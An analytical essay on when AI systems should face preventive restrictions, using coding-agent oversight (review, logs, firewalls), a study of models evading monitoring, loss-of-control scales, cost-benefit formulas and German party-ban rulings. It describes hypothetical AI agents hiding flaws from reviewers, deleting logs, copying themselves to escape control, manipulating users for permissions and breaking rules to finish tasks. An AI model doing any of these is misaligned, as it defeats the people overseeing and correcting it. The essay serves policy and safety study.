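# Capability thresholds for AI restrictions and the realistic prospect of subverting oversight

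## What it means for an AI system to be able to defeat its checks

Governments and AI companies sometimes restrict an AI system before it has done any harm. They may delay its release, limit who can use it, cut it off from the internet, or forbid anyone to build it. People disagree about what should trigger these preventive restrictions. Some think hostile aims or dangerous abilities are each enough. Others hold to a stricter test, the realistic-prospect condition, which allows a preventive restriction only if the system has a real chance of defeating the checks people have placed on it. Applying this test requires some idea of what the checks are and what a system would need to defeat them.

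### The checks on a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a request in ordinary language ("fix the login bug"), edits a program's files, tests the result and submits it. One example is Copilot cloud agent, from GitHub, a company that hosts software code.

According to GitHub's documentation, the agent can upload changes only to a single branch (a working copy separate from the main program), and a firewall restricts its internet access. Its sessions leave activity logs, and each change has a signature and a link to the log behind it. A human must review the work before it enters the main program, and neither the agent nor the person who asked for the changes can approve them. GitHub's user guide *Managing agent sessions* describes a "Stop session" button that ends the run and keeps whatever the agent has already uploaded.

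Oversight, in the broad sense, means all of these arrangements together: whatever lets people observe, limit, correct or stop a system. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for governance and for review after the fact, and keeps "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure. In those terms, the single-branch limit is control and the log is oversight. The distinction matters in practice because a log can't stop anything by itself. Somebody has to read it, understand it, and have some means of acting on it.

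*Article 14* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has a similar list. In the European Commission's text, the people who oversee a "high-risk" system must be able to monitor it, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Manheim and Homewood have a related worry that human review provides little more than a "veneer of human oversight" if the reviewer is there only to tick a box.

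Subversion means defeating these checks so that they no longer constrain the system, whether or not anyone notices. An ordinary mistake does not qualify. If a coding agent writes a careless bug and the reviewer misses it, the same reviewer still checks the agent's next change under the same limits. The checks would no longer constrain the agent if it found a password that let it merge its own work, or if it could reliably disguise harmful code as harmless, even though in the second case reviews would continue as usual.

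### Capability, propensity and opportunity

A system subverts its oversight only if capability, propensity and opportunity coincide. Capability is what the system can do. Propensity is how likely it is to do something it can do, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes as what it "tends" to do. Opportunity is what its surroundings allow, including its access, the actions it is permitted to take, and the gaps in the checks around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses slightly different names for these three conditions and treats all of them as necessary for a serious loss of control.

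The vocabulary for opportunity is the least settled. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide much of it into affordances (the resources and openings available to a system) and permissions (what it is authorised to do with them). For a coding agent, an internet connection is an affordance and the right to merge code is a permission. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, lists the level of human oversight among affordances and other sources of risk, alongside access to tools and computing power.

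"Hostile aims" loosely describes one kind of propensity, a steady tendency to act against the people in charge. The term does not imply consciousness or malice. The *International AI Safety Report* allows that the tendency may come from training that rewarded the wrong behaviour or from a person instructing the system to evade its overseers.

Capability and propensity do come apart in measurements. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), systems with similar capability profiles differed in traits such as risk aversion, and those differences predicted how they performed on tasks. These are tame traits, a long way from sabotage. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, came closer to the question. They borrowed from criminology the idea that harmful conduct takes motive, ability and weak control together, scored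 13 language models on a version of each using 29 tasks, and multiplied the results:

risk score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × evasion of monitoring

Because the factors are multiplied, the whole score is nearly zero if any one factor is nearly absent. For example, invented scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 average about 0.62, which looks alarming, but their product is about 0.04.

Huang and colleagues then ran the models through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective and a second AI model, auditing the record afterwards, missed it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 across models and 0.57 across pairs of model and scenario. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, a difference Huang and colleagues attribute to evasion of monitoring. These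 results are decent evidence that capability alone is a poor guide to risk, at least among these models, which are no longer the strongest available. They are weaker evidence that the three factors multiply, because the definition of a failure already required both harmful action and evasion.

The factors also affect one another. A system that is good at breaking into computers can obtain access that nobody granted. Stix and colleagues note that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting further permissions. When Huang and colleagues compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning, the reasoning versions scored higher on both capability and misaligned motive. A low score on opportunity today may therefore rise as capability grows.

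### A relation between a system and its safeguards

An AI system's ability to defeat its checks depends on the checks as well as the system. Unlike the ability to lift 100 kilograms, which depends only on the person, it resembles the ability to climb over a wall, which can change overnight if somebody lowers the wall.

The Copilot agent shows how easily the checks on a system can change. Its users can switch off one or more of the tools that scan its code for security problems, and they can customise or disable the firewall. Automated workflows wait for a person's approval by default, but users can let them run before anyone has looked at the code. None of these changes alters the underlying model, but they might give it a way past its checks that it didn't have before. The *International AI Safety Report* makes the same point by contrasting a system with access to cloud computing, which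 has chances to copy itself or create new computing resources, with a customer service chatbot, which does not.

Oversight also depends on people who can step in. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humans can lose control without any AI "gaining" it. Workers can lose skills after long reliance on AI assistance, or an organisation can cut staff in the false belief that AI can replace them, until nobody is left who could intervene. This isn't subversion, because no system has defeated a check, but it means that a system needs less ability to get past the checks that remain.

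The claim that a model cannot defeat its checks is incomplete unless it lists the checks, and it no longer applies once they change. Developers who publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produced, which are all anyone needs to run it) cannot make the claim for long, because whoever downloads the model decides which checks to use.

### Defeating one check and escaping control

Suppose a coding agent hides a flaw in its code and the reviewer approves it. One check has failed, but the log is still there, the signature shows where the flaw came from, and an administrator can undo the change and end the session. To escape control altogether, the agent would have to defeat those checks as well and keep them defeated, for instance by copying itself to computers its owners cannot reach and continuing to run there.

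Researchers mostly reserve the phrase "loss of control" for something like the second case. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI systems, distinguishes it from individual instances of unsanctioned behaviour in controlled settings. Definitions differ on how hard the loss must be to reverse. The European Commission's code requires only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, while the *International AI Safety Report* requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

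How much harder it is to defeat every check than to defeat one depends on how the checks fail. If an automated scan, a reviewer and a log audit each independently miss a hidden flaw one time in ten, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If whatever hides the flaw from one check also hides it from the other two, the figure is one in ten. An agent that gains control of an administrator's account may be able to turn off all three at once, in which case the number of checks hardly matters.

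Stix and colleagues sort events on a scale by severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. The scale measures consequences, which correspond only loosely to the number of checks defeated. One failed check could cause a disaster if it was the only one keeping an AI system out of a power grid, while a system that defeats every check inside a sealed test environment may harm nobody.

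Anyone who wants to restrict systems with a realistic prospect of subverting oversight therefore has to decide how much subversion counts. If fooling one reviewer once is enough, a great many coding agents qualify. If only permanent escape is enough, the restriction can come too late to help because, as Huang and colleagues stress, loss of control becomes fully observable only after people can no longer contain the system. The most workable reading lies between these two and requires that the checks, taken together, fail for long enough, or in a critical enough place, to allow serious harm.

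### Four rules and three systems

There are at least four rules that a company or a government could follow:

- **Aims:** restrict a system that shows hostile aims, however weak it is, on the ground that the aims are warning enough.
- **Capability:** restrict a system once it reaches a certain level of ability, whatever its aims and surroundings, because aims are hard to verify and surroundings change.
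- **Prospect:** restrict a system only if it has a realistic prospect of subverting its oversight, since restrictions are costly and a hopeless threat does little damage.
- **Harm:** restrict a system only after it has done something harmful, because predictions are often wrong.

The first of three hypothetical coding agents is hostile but weak. In repeated tests, it tries to delete its own logs and always fails, because the logs are on a machine it cannot reach and its attempts are clumsy enough for any reviewer to spot.

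The second system is capable but well contained. It can find security flaws that experts miss, and it could probably write some that they would miss. Testers have found no persistent hostility in it, though it occasionally breaks a rule to get a task done. It has no internet connection, it can change only one branch, and two careful people read everything it submits.

The third system is capable and weakly contained. It is the same model as the second, but the firm running it has given it open internet access and lets its code run without review. The one remaining reviewer approves forty changes a day without reading them.

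None of the three has yet done any harm. The rules give these verdicts:

| System | Aims | Capability | Prospect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile but weak | Restrict | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Capable, well contained | Leave alone | Restrict | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Capable, weakly contained | Leave alone | Restrict | Restrict | Leave alone |

Only the aims rule would restrict an agent that is hostile but weak. Courts have faced a similar question in deciding whether the state may ban a political party that wants to abolish the constitutional order but has no hope of doing so. Their judgments contain the best-developed version of the realistic-prospect condition.

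The weakly contained agent is the most dangerous of the three systems, but the aims rule does not restrict it, because a habit of breaking rules to finish a task does not amount to hostility. The capability and prospect rules both restrict it. The firm can lift the prospect rule's restriction by restoring the firewall and the careful reviewers, but the capability rule would still apply because the model would be as capable as before.

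The hard case is the well-contained agent, for which the prospect rule is ambiguous. This agent escapes restriction only because people already limit its access and read its work, and those limits are themselves restrictions. Judging the agent by what it could do without any checks gives nearly the same answer as the capability rule. Judging it by what it could do under its present checks leaves it free of further restriction, but only while those checks stay in place. The second reading keeps the prospect rule distinct from the capability rule, and it requires the firm to keep maintaining the checks and showing that they work.

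The *International AI Safety Report* identifies a gap in the evidence about when a model becomes likely enough to undermine control to warrant mandatory safeguards. It adds that capabilities may interact in ways that make it hard to tell when a model has passed that point.

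## Arguments for and against waiting until subversion is a realistic prospect

One way to decide how likely is likely enough is to compare the harm a restriction would prevent with what the restriction would cost. Let p be the probability that a system subverts its oversight if nobody restricts it, and q the probability if somebody does. Let L be the loss that subversion would cause, and B the cost of the restriction, including the benefits people give up. The expected-loss rule is to restrict if

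(p − q) × L > B

The left-hand side is the loss that the restriction prevents on average. American judges applied a similar formula in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), a case about leaders of the Communist Party.

Suppose that L is 1,000,000 (in any unit), B is 100, p is 0.001 and q is 0. The restriction then prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, which is ten times B, so the rule favours it. Few people would call one chance in a thousand a realistic prospect, so the realistic-prospect condition would not restrict the system. With these values of L, B and q, the rule favours restriction whenever p is above B/L, which is one in ten thousand.

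The condition limits when people may impose a restriction but never requires one, so it is often compatible with the expected-loss rule. If p were 0.3 and L only 200, a restriction costing 100 would prevent an expected loss of 60. The condition would permit that restriction and the rule would not justify it, so a government could follow both by doing nothing. They conflict when subversion is unlikely but the loss would be enormous, which is how many people see advanced AI. Anyone who wants to keep the condition in those cases needs a reason that the expected-loss rule doesn't take into account.

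Some apparent conflicts disappear once the probability is stated for a specific time period. If a coding agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past its checks in each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one success in a thousand sessions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. From here on, p is the probability over the whole period the restriction would last.

### The rights of the people restricted

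A preventive ban takes something away from people who have not yet done anything wrong. One could count this infringement as part of B, the burden of the restriction. If it raised B to 2,000, the rule would no longer favour restriction in the example, but it would do so again if L were 10 million instead of 1 million. Rights are an independent ground for the condition only if they limit what a government may do to people even when the expected benefit is large.

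John Rawls defends a limit of this sort in section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he considers whether a society committed to equal liberty must tolerate a sect that rejects it. He argues that the sect has no right to complain if others suppress it, because people can complain only about violations of principles they accept. Other citizens may still object, since justice forbids taking away anyone's equal liberty without sufficient reason, and a creed's intolerance is not sufficient reason on its own. *Toleration* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, describes the mistake Rawls has in mind as inferring "we may suppress them" from "they cannot complain". Rawls holds that the tolerant may restrict the intolerant only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger.

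This is close to the realistic-prospect condition, although Rawls names no probability. His argument also rests partly on a prediction that people who live under just institutions, and benefit from them, will come to support them, so tolerance gives an intolerant sect time to become more tolerant. Rawls allows that a sect might start so strong, or grow so fast, that this cannot happen in time, and he thinks philosophy alone cannot settle what to do then. AI looks a lot like that exception, since its capability can grow quickly and there is little reason to expect that leaving a hostile system alone would make it less hostile.

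Karl Popper's note on the "paradox of tolerance", in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), contains passages close to both the prospect rule and the aims rule. Popper argues that unlimited tolerance would allow the intolerant to destroy tolerance itself. Readers still disagree about what follows, as in the online discussion *Does Popper's Paradox of Tolerance defend free speech or censorship?*, which quotes Popper's statement that suppression would be "most unwise" as long as argument and public opinion can keep the intolerant in check. On this view, suppression becomes warranted when those checks fail, much as under the prospect rule. Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, quotes the note to argue that Popper did not advocate censorship. But in the note's last lines, which the blog post *Karl Popper on the Limits of Tolerance* (2015) reproduces, Popper writes that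 any movement preaching intolerance "places itself outside the law" and that incitement to intolerance should be a crime. This is close to the aims rule because it does not require that the movement could succeed.

The legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner discuss the general problem in *Preventive Justice* (2014), which covers coercive measures from police searches to the detention of people with contagious diseases. Carvalho's *Review of Preventive Justice* (2015) summarises the book as arguing that the state has a duty to protect people from harm and a duty to respect individual rights, and that the first tends to displace the second. The web page of the University of Oxford's *Preventive Justice Project*, which produced the book, describes the paradox that measures states take in the name of security can weaken an older kind of security, that of the individual against the state.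 Ashworth and Zedner accept prevention but want it to have procedural safeguards, principled limits and independent review.

Carvalho mainly criticizes the book for extending the principles of punishment to prevention without examining prevention on its own terms. This criticism bears on whether restrictions should wait until subversion is a realistic prospect. Punishment needs proof of wrongdoing because it blames somebody. Delaying the release of an AI model is more like quarantine, which blames nobody, though the delay may cost the developer a great deal.

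Restricting an AI system also restricts the people who build and use it, whatever rights the system itself may have. Keeping a coding agent off the internet takes away some of their convenience and income, which is a much smaller loss than the say in government that people lose when their political party is banned. The rights of developers and users therefore support a high bar for bans on research or on building a system at all, but do little to support one for monitoring and access limits.

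### Distrust of small probabilities

The example's conclusion depended on the figure of 0.001, and nobody has a reliable method for estimating such a figure for a new AI system. Criminal justice has a similar problem. In *Interview with Professors Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner* (Tzannetaki and Billis, 2020), Ashworth said that the evidence behind detaining people as dangerous is "really not very strong". His example was Imprisonment for Public Protection, a sentence in England and Wales that kept many offenders in prison far longer than their crimes warranted.

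Prediction is especially hard when the event is rare. Suppose that one system in a thousand would subvert its oversight, and that a test gives the right answer 99% of the time for dangerous and harmless systems alike. Among a thousand systems, the test will almost certainly flag the dangerous one, but also about ten harmless ones, so only about 9% of flagged systems are dangerous. The expected-loss rule still supports restricting all eleven, because doing so causes a loss of 1,100 and very probably prevents a loss of 1,000,000. Many people would refuse this trade if each false alarm put an innocent person in prison, but they would do so because of the prisoners' rights, not the error rate.

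Uncertainty about p does not automatically favour waiting either. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.00001. The average is about 0.005, almost all of it from the higher value, so the restriction prevents an expected loss of about 5,000, five times as much as before. Someone who distrusts the original estimate could therefore end up more willing to restrict.

A better reason for distrust is that tiny probabilities appear on every side of a decision. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, uses this point against the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulators to act even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He calls the principle "literally paralyzing" because every option in the relevant cases, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Restricting an AI system might deprive defenders of a tool for finding security flaws,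 or help a less careful developer take the lead. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000,000 in this way would cancel the whole benefit of the restriction in the example. Someone who counts imagined disasters on only one side can justify almost any ban, or almost any refusal to impose one.

In a shorter article, Sunstein still accepts that it makes sense to spend money on reducing a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do with terrorism. The argument from distrust therefore supports a demand for evidence more than it supports a minimum probability. An estimate of one in a thousand deserves a response if a system escaped in five of 5,000 lifelike trials, but it deserves much less weight if it comes from a panel whose members were merely reluctant to write down zero.

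On this reading, subversion is a realistic prospect, even if an improbable one, when someone can name the checks, describe how the system would get past them, and point to evidence that the system can perform the steps.

### Abuse of the power to ban

A government that can ban things because of what they might do will sometimes deliberately misuse that power. This worry is prominent in the debate over militant democracy, the doctrine that a democracy may restrict those who would use its freedoms to abolish it. The legal scholar Karl Löwenstein developed the doctrine in 1937 in response to fascism. *Regulating Parties by Constitutional Rules in Liberal Democracies* (Botelho and Garoupa, 2023) reviews the objections raised since then. Deciding who counts as an enemy of democracy may be partly arbitrary, governments may use bans against their competitors, and a power to ban extremists may expand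 to cover any dissent.

Botelho and Garoupa treat the problem as a balance between the mistake of tolerating a party that would destroy democracy and the mistake of banning one that would not. In their data on 37 liberal democracies, the rules on parties vary with measures of freedom and with whether a country has a common-law tradition. This is evidence that countries weigh the two mistakes differently, but it can't show which country weighs them correctly.

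The same abuse could happen with AI. A company might lobby for a ban on a "dangerous" capability that only its rivals are about to sell, or officials might restrict a developer that had refused them a contract. If they first had to show a realistic prospect of subversion, which is much harder than alleging hostile aims, they would need evidence that a court or an outside expert could examine.

But a forecast also leaves officials a lot of discretion, since those who want a ban can choose pessimistic assumptions. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 blog post, recommends precise limits instead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.) Its model is nuclear agreements, which rely on quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium rather than a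 definition of a weapon that could end humanity. Such limits constrain officials as well as companies. If the main worry is that officials will abuse their discretion, the capability rule is probably better than the prospect rule, provided someone can measure the capability.

### Proportionality

Lawyers call a measure proportionate if it is suitable, necessary and not excessive. A restriction is suitable if it reduces the risk, so that q is lower than p. It is necessary if no milder measure would do about as well, and it is not excessive if its benefit outweighs its burden. The expected-loss rule covers suitability and excess, but it leaves out necessity if it only compares one restriction with doing nothing.

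Suppose that closer monitoring, which costs 10, would cut the probability of subversion in the original example from 0.001 to 0.0001, preventing an expected loss of 900. The restriction, which costs 100, could then prevent only the remaining expected loss of 100, so it would no longer satisfy the rule.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023) similarly argue in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* for restricting AI capabilities when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene. They worry that a blunt restriction may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. For example, when they were writing, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request to show Joe Biden announcing a campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell write about people who misuse AI, but their reasoning also applies to systems that might subvert oversight, because developers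 have many options short of a ban there too. They can filter what a model produces, check who its users are, or keep the model on their own servers so that they can withdraw access later.

Proportionality also makes the required probability depend on the restriction. With L at 1,000,000 and restrictions that work perfectly, some invented costs give these results:

| Restriction | Cost (B) | Restrict if p is above |
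|---|---:|---:|
| Extra logging | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Delayed release | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ban on building such systems | 50,000 | 1 in 20 |

Many people would call one chance in 20 a realistic prospect. Hardly anyone would say that of one in 100,000, but it would be strange to make a company wait for the danger to grow before it could keep better logs. Requiring a realistic prospect is most plausible for severe restrictions. Party bans are among the most severe political restrictions, and Germany's Constitutional Court applies its own version of the requirement to them. Even for severe restrictions, proportionality alone sets no fixed minimum probability. If L were a hundred times larger, the threshold for the outright ban would fall to one in 2,000, and only the argument from rights would still support waiting for a higher probability.

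### Waiting until a ban no longer works

A restriction is itself a check on a system, so if people wait until the system can defeat its checks, it may be able to defeat the restriction too. Waiting therefore raises both the chance that the system can subvert oversight and the chance that the restriction will fail.

For example, suppose that p = 0.001 and q = 0 at first, but they could later reach p = 0.3 and q = 0.25. A restriction at the later stage would still easily pass the expected-loss rule, since it would prevent an expected loss of 50,000, but an expected loss of 250,000 would remain. If there is a one-in-ten chance of reaching that stage, and an early restriction would have avoided it, then waiting adds an expected loss of about 25,000, compared with 100 for acting early. This is the strongest objection to the condition, and it applies even if nobody thinks the system is dangerous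 today.

Governments can also lose the ability to enforce a ban without any action by the AI systems themselves. *The Closing Window*, by Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 ways this could happen. It rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The spread of AI chips to places that governments can't track is rated difficult to reverse, while releasing a catastrophically dangerous model, or even just training one, is rated almost impossible.

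Training is on that list because a finished model takes few resources to store and run. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Training also leaves copies of the model on many machines, and the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. According to Barnett, nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

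Better algorithms make the problem worse. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the slowest rate and about 28 at the fastest. Inspectors could probably find 11,000 chips from their electricity use, but 28 would fit in a cupboard and be much harder to detect.

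The reversibility ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and the range from 3 to 60 is so wide that it could leave either months or years to act. The definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is also very broad, because it includes any model that somebody could modify to help develop a dangerous successor. That might cover a good deal of ordinary research. But the argument about copies does not depend on the ratings or the definition. Once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, it may be too late for any restriction to work.

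Barnett adds that there are no clear "points of no return", so governments may learn that they have passed one only afterwards, and should therefore act early. Taken far enough, this reasoning would always favor acting earlier, because any date might already be too late. Sunstein's objection that early action has its own risks also applies. But the measures Barnett recommends are modest, and include tracking AI chips, developing ways to monitor how people use them, requiring developers to report on capabilities, and starting talks between the United States and China. None of them would halt development. The expected-loss rule supports low-burden measures like these even at low probabilities, and the arguments for waiting barely apply to them.

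### The size of a safety margin

A defender of the condition can answer the objection by setting the threshold for restrictions below the capability level that would be dangerous. The size of this safety margin depends on how fast capability grows and how slowly people respond.

Let H be the level of capability at which a system would have a realistic prospect of defeating its present checks, and T the level that triggers the restriction. Capability doubles every d months, assessors test the system every i months, and it takes a months to get from a worrying result to a working restriction. In the worst case, the system scores just below T in one assessment. It then improves for i months before anyone tests it again, and for another a months before the restriction takes effect. Its capability grows over that time by a factor of 2^((i + a)/d), so keeping it below H requires

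T ≤ H ÷ 2^((i + a)/d)

If capability doubles every four months and assessments are six months apart, capability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between assessments. If acting takes another two months, the total growth is 2^(8/4) = 4, so the trigger should be no higher than a quarter of the danger level.

To make this concrete, suppose assessors measure capability by the longest hacking task that a system can usually complete, timed by how long an expert would need. If the danger level is 40 hours, the trigger is 10 hours. Other invented values give quite different triggers:

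| Doubling time | Between assessments | Time to act | Growth before restriction | Trigger (danger level 40 hours) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 months | 1 month | 1 month | 1.4-fold | 28 hours |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2 months | 4-fold | 10 hours |
| 4 months | 6 months | 6 months | 8-fold | 5 hours |
| 2 months | 6 months | 2 months | 16-fold | 2.5 hours |

The same reasoning applies to a limit on the computing power developers may use in training. Barnett's range implies that the computing power needed to build a dangerous model falls by a factor of 2 to 15 over eight months, so the limit should be between a half and a fifteenth of the amount that is dangerous today.

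The formula assumes that H is known, but it won't be. If experts put the danger level anywhere from 20 to 80 hours, a cautious regulator would start from 20 and set the trigger at 5. If the true level turned out to be 80, the restriction would take effect two doublings, or eight months, too early. Better research on the checks would shorten that period of unnecessary restriction.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but a new model may be far ahead of the last one, and Barnett points out that nobody knows exactly what a system will be able to do before it is trained. Developers would therefore need to test each new model before anyone uses it, as well as at regular intervals, and set a margin that allows for jumps. If tests can miss half of a system's ability, the trigger also has to be halved.

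With a margin, the condition requires only a realistic prospect that a system could subvert its oversight before people are next able to stop it, even if it could not do so today. This seems a fair reading of the original idea, since a threat that will mature before anyone can respond has some prospect of success.

The reading fails when the response is very slow. If an international ban took three years to negotiate and enforce, and assessments were six months apart, the total delay would be 42 months. Capability that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of about 1,450 in that time. A trigger set low enough to allow for that growth would catch nearly every system, so the prospect rule would become a capability rule with a tiny threshold. Governments that had already located the chips, drafted the ban and agreed on inspections might be able to act within two months, which would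 cut the total delay to eight months and the factor to 4. Measures like Barnett's are most valuable as preparation, because they make it safer to wait before imposing the ban.

### How the condition changes incentives

Under the prospect rule, a company can postpone a restriction by improving its checks. Suppose better monitoring and containment raise the danger level from 40 hours to 80. The trigger then rises from 10 hours to 20, and the restriction arrives one doubling, or four months, later. If each extra month is worth $50 million to the company, it has a reason to spend up to $200 million on those checks. It has no such incentive under the capability rule, which would restrict the system at the same point however well the company contained it. Under the prospect rule, a company that tests more often and can shut a system down faster also needs a smaller margin, so its restriction comes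 later. In the table above, monthly assessments and a one-month response raise the trigger from 10 hours to 28.

This is probably the best practical argument for the condition. But the company gains just as much from checks that only look better. It could choose easy tests, stop searching for weaknesses, or hire experts who set a high threshold for danger. The lawyer's post on AGI bans compares this to corporate tax avoidance, where a multinational can obey the letter of the law and still escape perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to achieve. Fines may not help much if the company can treat them as a cost of doing business.

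Checks are also harder to measure than capabilities, since a check that nobody has seriously tried to defeat looks the same as one that works. A regulator could refuse to count a check until outsiders have tried and failed to defeat it. The burden of proof would then fall on the company, which knows the most about its own systems and has the most to gain from delaying restrictions.

Genuine improvements to oversight can also have a perverse effect. A company that postpones a restriction by building better checks will run more capable systems, which could do more damage if the checks failed. If the new checks halve the probability of subversion, but the company then runs a system that could cause twice the loss, the expected loss is unchanged.

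## What courts have required before restricting subversive parties

Judges who rule on party bans must decide how likely subversion has to be before the state may act, using evidence about real parties' members, votes and violence. Their answers have differed widely. In 1956 West Germany's Constitutional Court banned a party without requiring that it have any chance of success. Since 2017 the same court has required at least a possibility of success. The US Supreme Court has required since 1969 that lawbreaking be likely and imminent, though this standard applies to punishing speech rather than banning parties.

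### Where militant democracy came from

Karl Löwenstein, a Munich lawyer who left Germany after the Nazis took power, set out the doctrine of militant democracy in two articles in the *American Political Science Review* in 1937. He thought fascism was less a set of ideas than a technique for gaining power, and that it worked because democracies gave their enemies free speech, seats in parliament and the protection of the courts. Löwenstein wanted democracies to restrict fascist movements, even if that meant violating their own principles for a while. His second article surveyed laws that European countries had already passed, such as bans on private militias and political uniforms.

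Löwenstein did not set a minimum probability of success. The movements he had in mind already governed Italy and Germany, so he had little reason to consider how a democracy should treat movements with no chance of success. The Nazis' record also suggests that a party's weakness can be temporary. They won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928, 18.3% in September 1930 and about 37% in July 1932.

Article 21(2) of West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, reflects this experience. Under it, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", which the Constitutional Court now takes to mean human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Only that court can ban a party, and only the federal government, the Bundestag or the Bundesrat (the two chambers of parliament) can ask it to. According to Tageblatt's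 *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026), the court has banned two parties in 75 years. The first, in 1952, was the Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazi party. It had won 11% of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony a year earlier.

### The ban on the German Communists

The second was the Communist Party of Germany (KPD), whose share of the federal vote had fallen from 5.7% in 1949 to 2.2% in 1953, when it lost all its seats in the Bundestag. The government had applied for the ban in 1951, but the court did not grant it until August 1956.

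To ban the KPD in 1956, the judges required an actively combative, aggressive attitude towards the constitutional order, not merely a belief in Marxism. They found this attitude in the party's programme and its campaigns for revolution and a dictatorship of the proletariat. *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, the Constitutional Court, 2017) summarises the 1956 rule as allowing a ban even if the party had no foreseeable prospect of achieving its aims.

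The court's rule was close to the aims rule, but it also required that the party act on its aims. It would have allowed the ban even without the KPD's support from East Germany and the Soviet Union, which arguably made the party more dangerous than its votes suggested.

### The refusal to ban the NPD

The National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964, survived two attempts to ban it. *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* (Theil 2017) explains that the first ended in 2003, chiefly because the intelligence services had informants high up in the party. A party's statements are poor evidence of its aims if the state's informants helped to write them. The Bundesrat applied for a ban again in December 2013, and the court unanimously rejected the application in January 2017.

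The court did so even though it found the party's aims unconstitutional. The NPD wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community", in which people of foreign descent would have almost no rights. The judges also found that the party worked towards this systematically, through training, campaigns and a written strategy. Like the coding agent, the NPD was hostile but weak.

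The Bundesverfassungsgericht called the missing element potentiality. It now requires "specific and weighty indications" that a party's action against the constitutional order could at least possibly succeed. The party must have enough influence that success is not "entirely unlikely", and it must use that influence. Molier and Rijpkema (2018) considered the change important enough to title their commentary on the case *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime*.

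To assess potentiality, the judges looked at the party's membership and whether it was growing, its organisation, money and ability to campaign, its election results, publications and allies, the offices it held, and the methods it used. They found very little on any of these counts:

| Evidence | What the court found |
|---|---|
| Members | 28,000 in 1969, but fewer than 6,000 by the time of the case |
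| National votes | 1.3% in the 2013 federal election and 1.0% in the 2014 European election |
| State votes | Between 0.2% (Bremen) and 4.9% (Saxony) in the latest elections |
| Seats | One in the European Parliament, none in the federal or state parliaments, and about 350 of more than 200,000 local seats |
| Allies | No other party in the parliaments was willing to work with it |
| Mobilisation | Attendance at one series of anti-asylum marches fell from over 1,500 across three events to about 250 when the party took a more prominent role |
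| Local dominance | One tiny village, Jamel, which the court treated as a special case |
| Violence | About 20 offences in more than ten years, mostly scuffles around political events |

The Bundesrat had pointed to places where the NPD did much better, with up to 27.2% of the local vote. Most of these places were so small that the party still won no council seat. In Anklam, a town that the Bundesrat described as a zone of NPD dominance, the party had 9.3% of the vote and two of the 25 seats. The judges also noted that several local groups there were campaigning against right-wing extremism.

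The judges were strict about which acts of intimidation they would attribute to the party. The Bundesrat cited 1,031 offences against asylum seekers' homes in 2015, of which 177 were violent. The court did not count these offences because nobody had shown a specific link to the NPD, and helping to create a hostile climate was not enough. It also gave little weight to a list of 57 convictions of party officials, since they covered 25 years and many had no political background. The judges accepted that some people felt seriously threatened, but left that problem to the police and the criminal courts.

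The potentiality test sets a lower bar than the phrase "realistic prospect" might suggest. The court gave no number, but "not entirely unlikely" could plausibly mean a chance of a few percent. It rejected waiting until success was probable, because Article 21(2) is meant to stop a movement like the Nazis early. It also did not require a specific existing danger. The NPD escaped a ban because its chances were negligible, but a party that was merely unlikely to win power might have been banned.

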